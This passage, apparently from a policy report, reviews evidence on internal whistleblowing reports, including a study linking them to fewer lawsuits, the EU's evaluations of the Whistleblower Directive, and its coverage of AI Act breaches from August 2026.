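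Using the records of a large provider of reporting systems, the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were smaller. The finding supports the warning in ISO 37002 that an absence of reports is not necessarily good news. It does not prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because a well-managed company may both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

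The result also depends on problems leading to lawsuits or fines. These are reasonable measures of fraud or harassment, which companies have dealt with for decades. But a developer could ignore every report about a dangerous model for years without being fined, if the danger was lawful or had not yet caused harm.

### What the EU has measured

The EU has mainly studied how the directive is written into law, rather than what employers do with reports. The European Commission's 2024 report and the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's 2026 review both assess national statutes. The EESC's evaluation of the same year also drew on country visits, which can reveal problems that a statute does not show, but a few visits can't establish how often employers act on reports.

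Better figures would have to come from employers, but the directive does not require them to disclose how many internal reports they receive or confirm. The yearly statistics under Article 27 cover only reports to authorities. The French ombudsman has observed that internal channels still receive few reports, which is one of the few official statements on their use. The low number could mean that staff in France have little to report, that they settle matters with their managers, or that they don't trust the channels.

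Article 27 also required the Commission to report by 17 December 2025 on the impact of the national laws. The Commission missed that date and was still working on the evaluation in late November 2026. The report will contain little about AI developers, because the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026.
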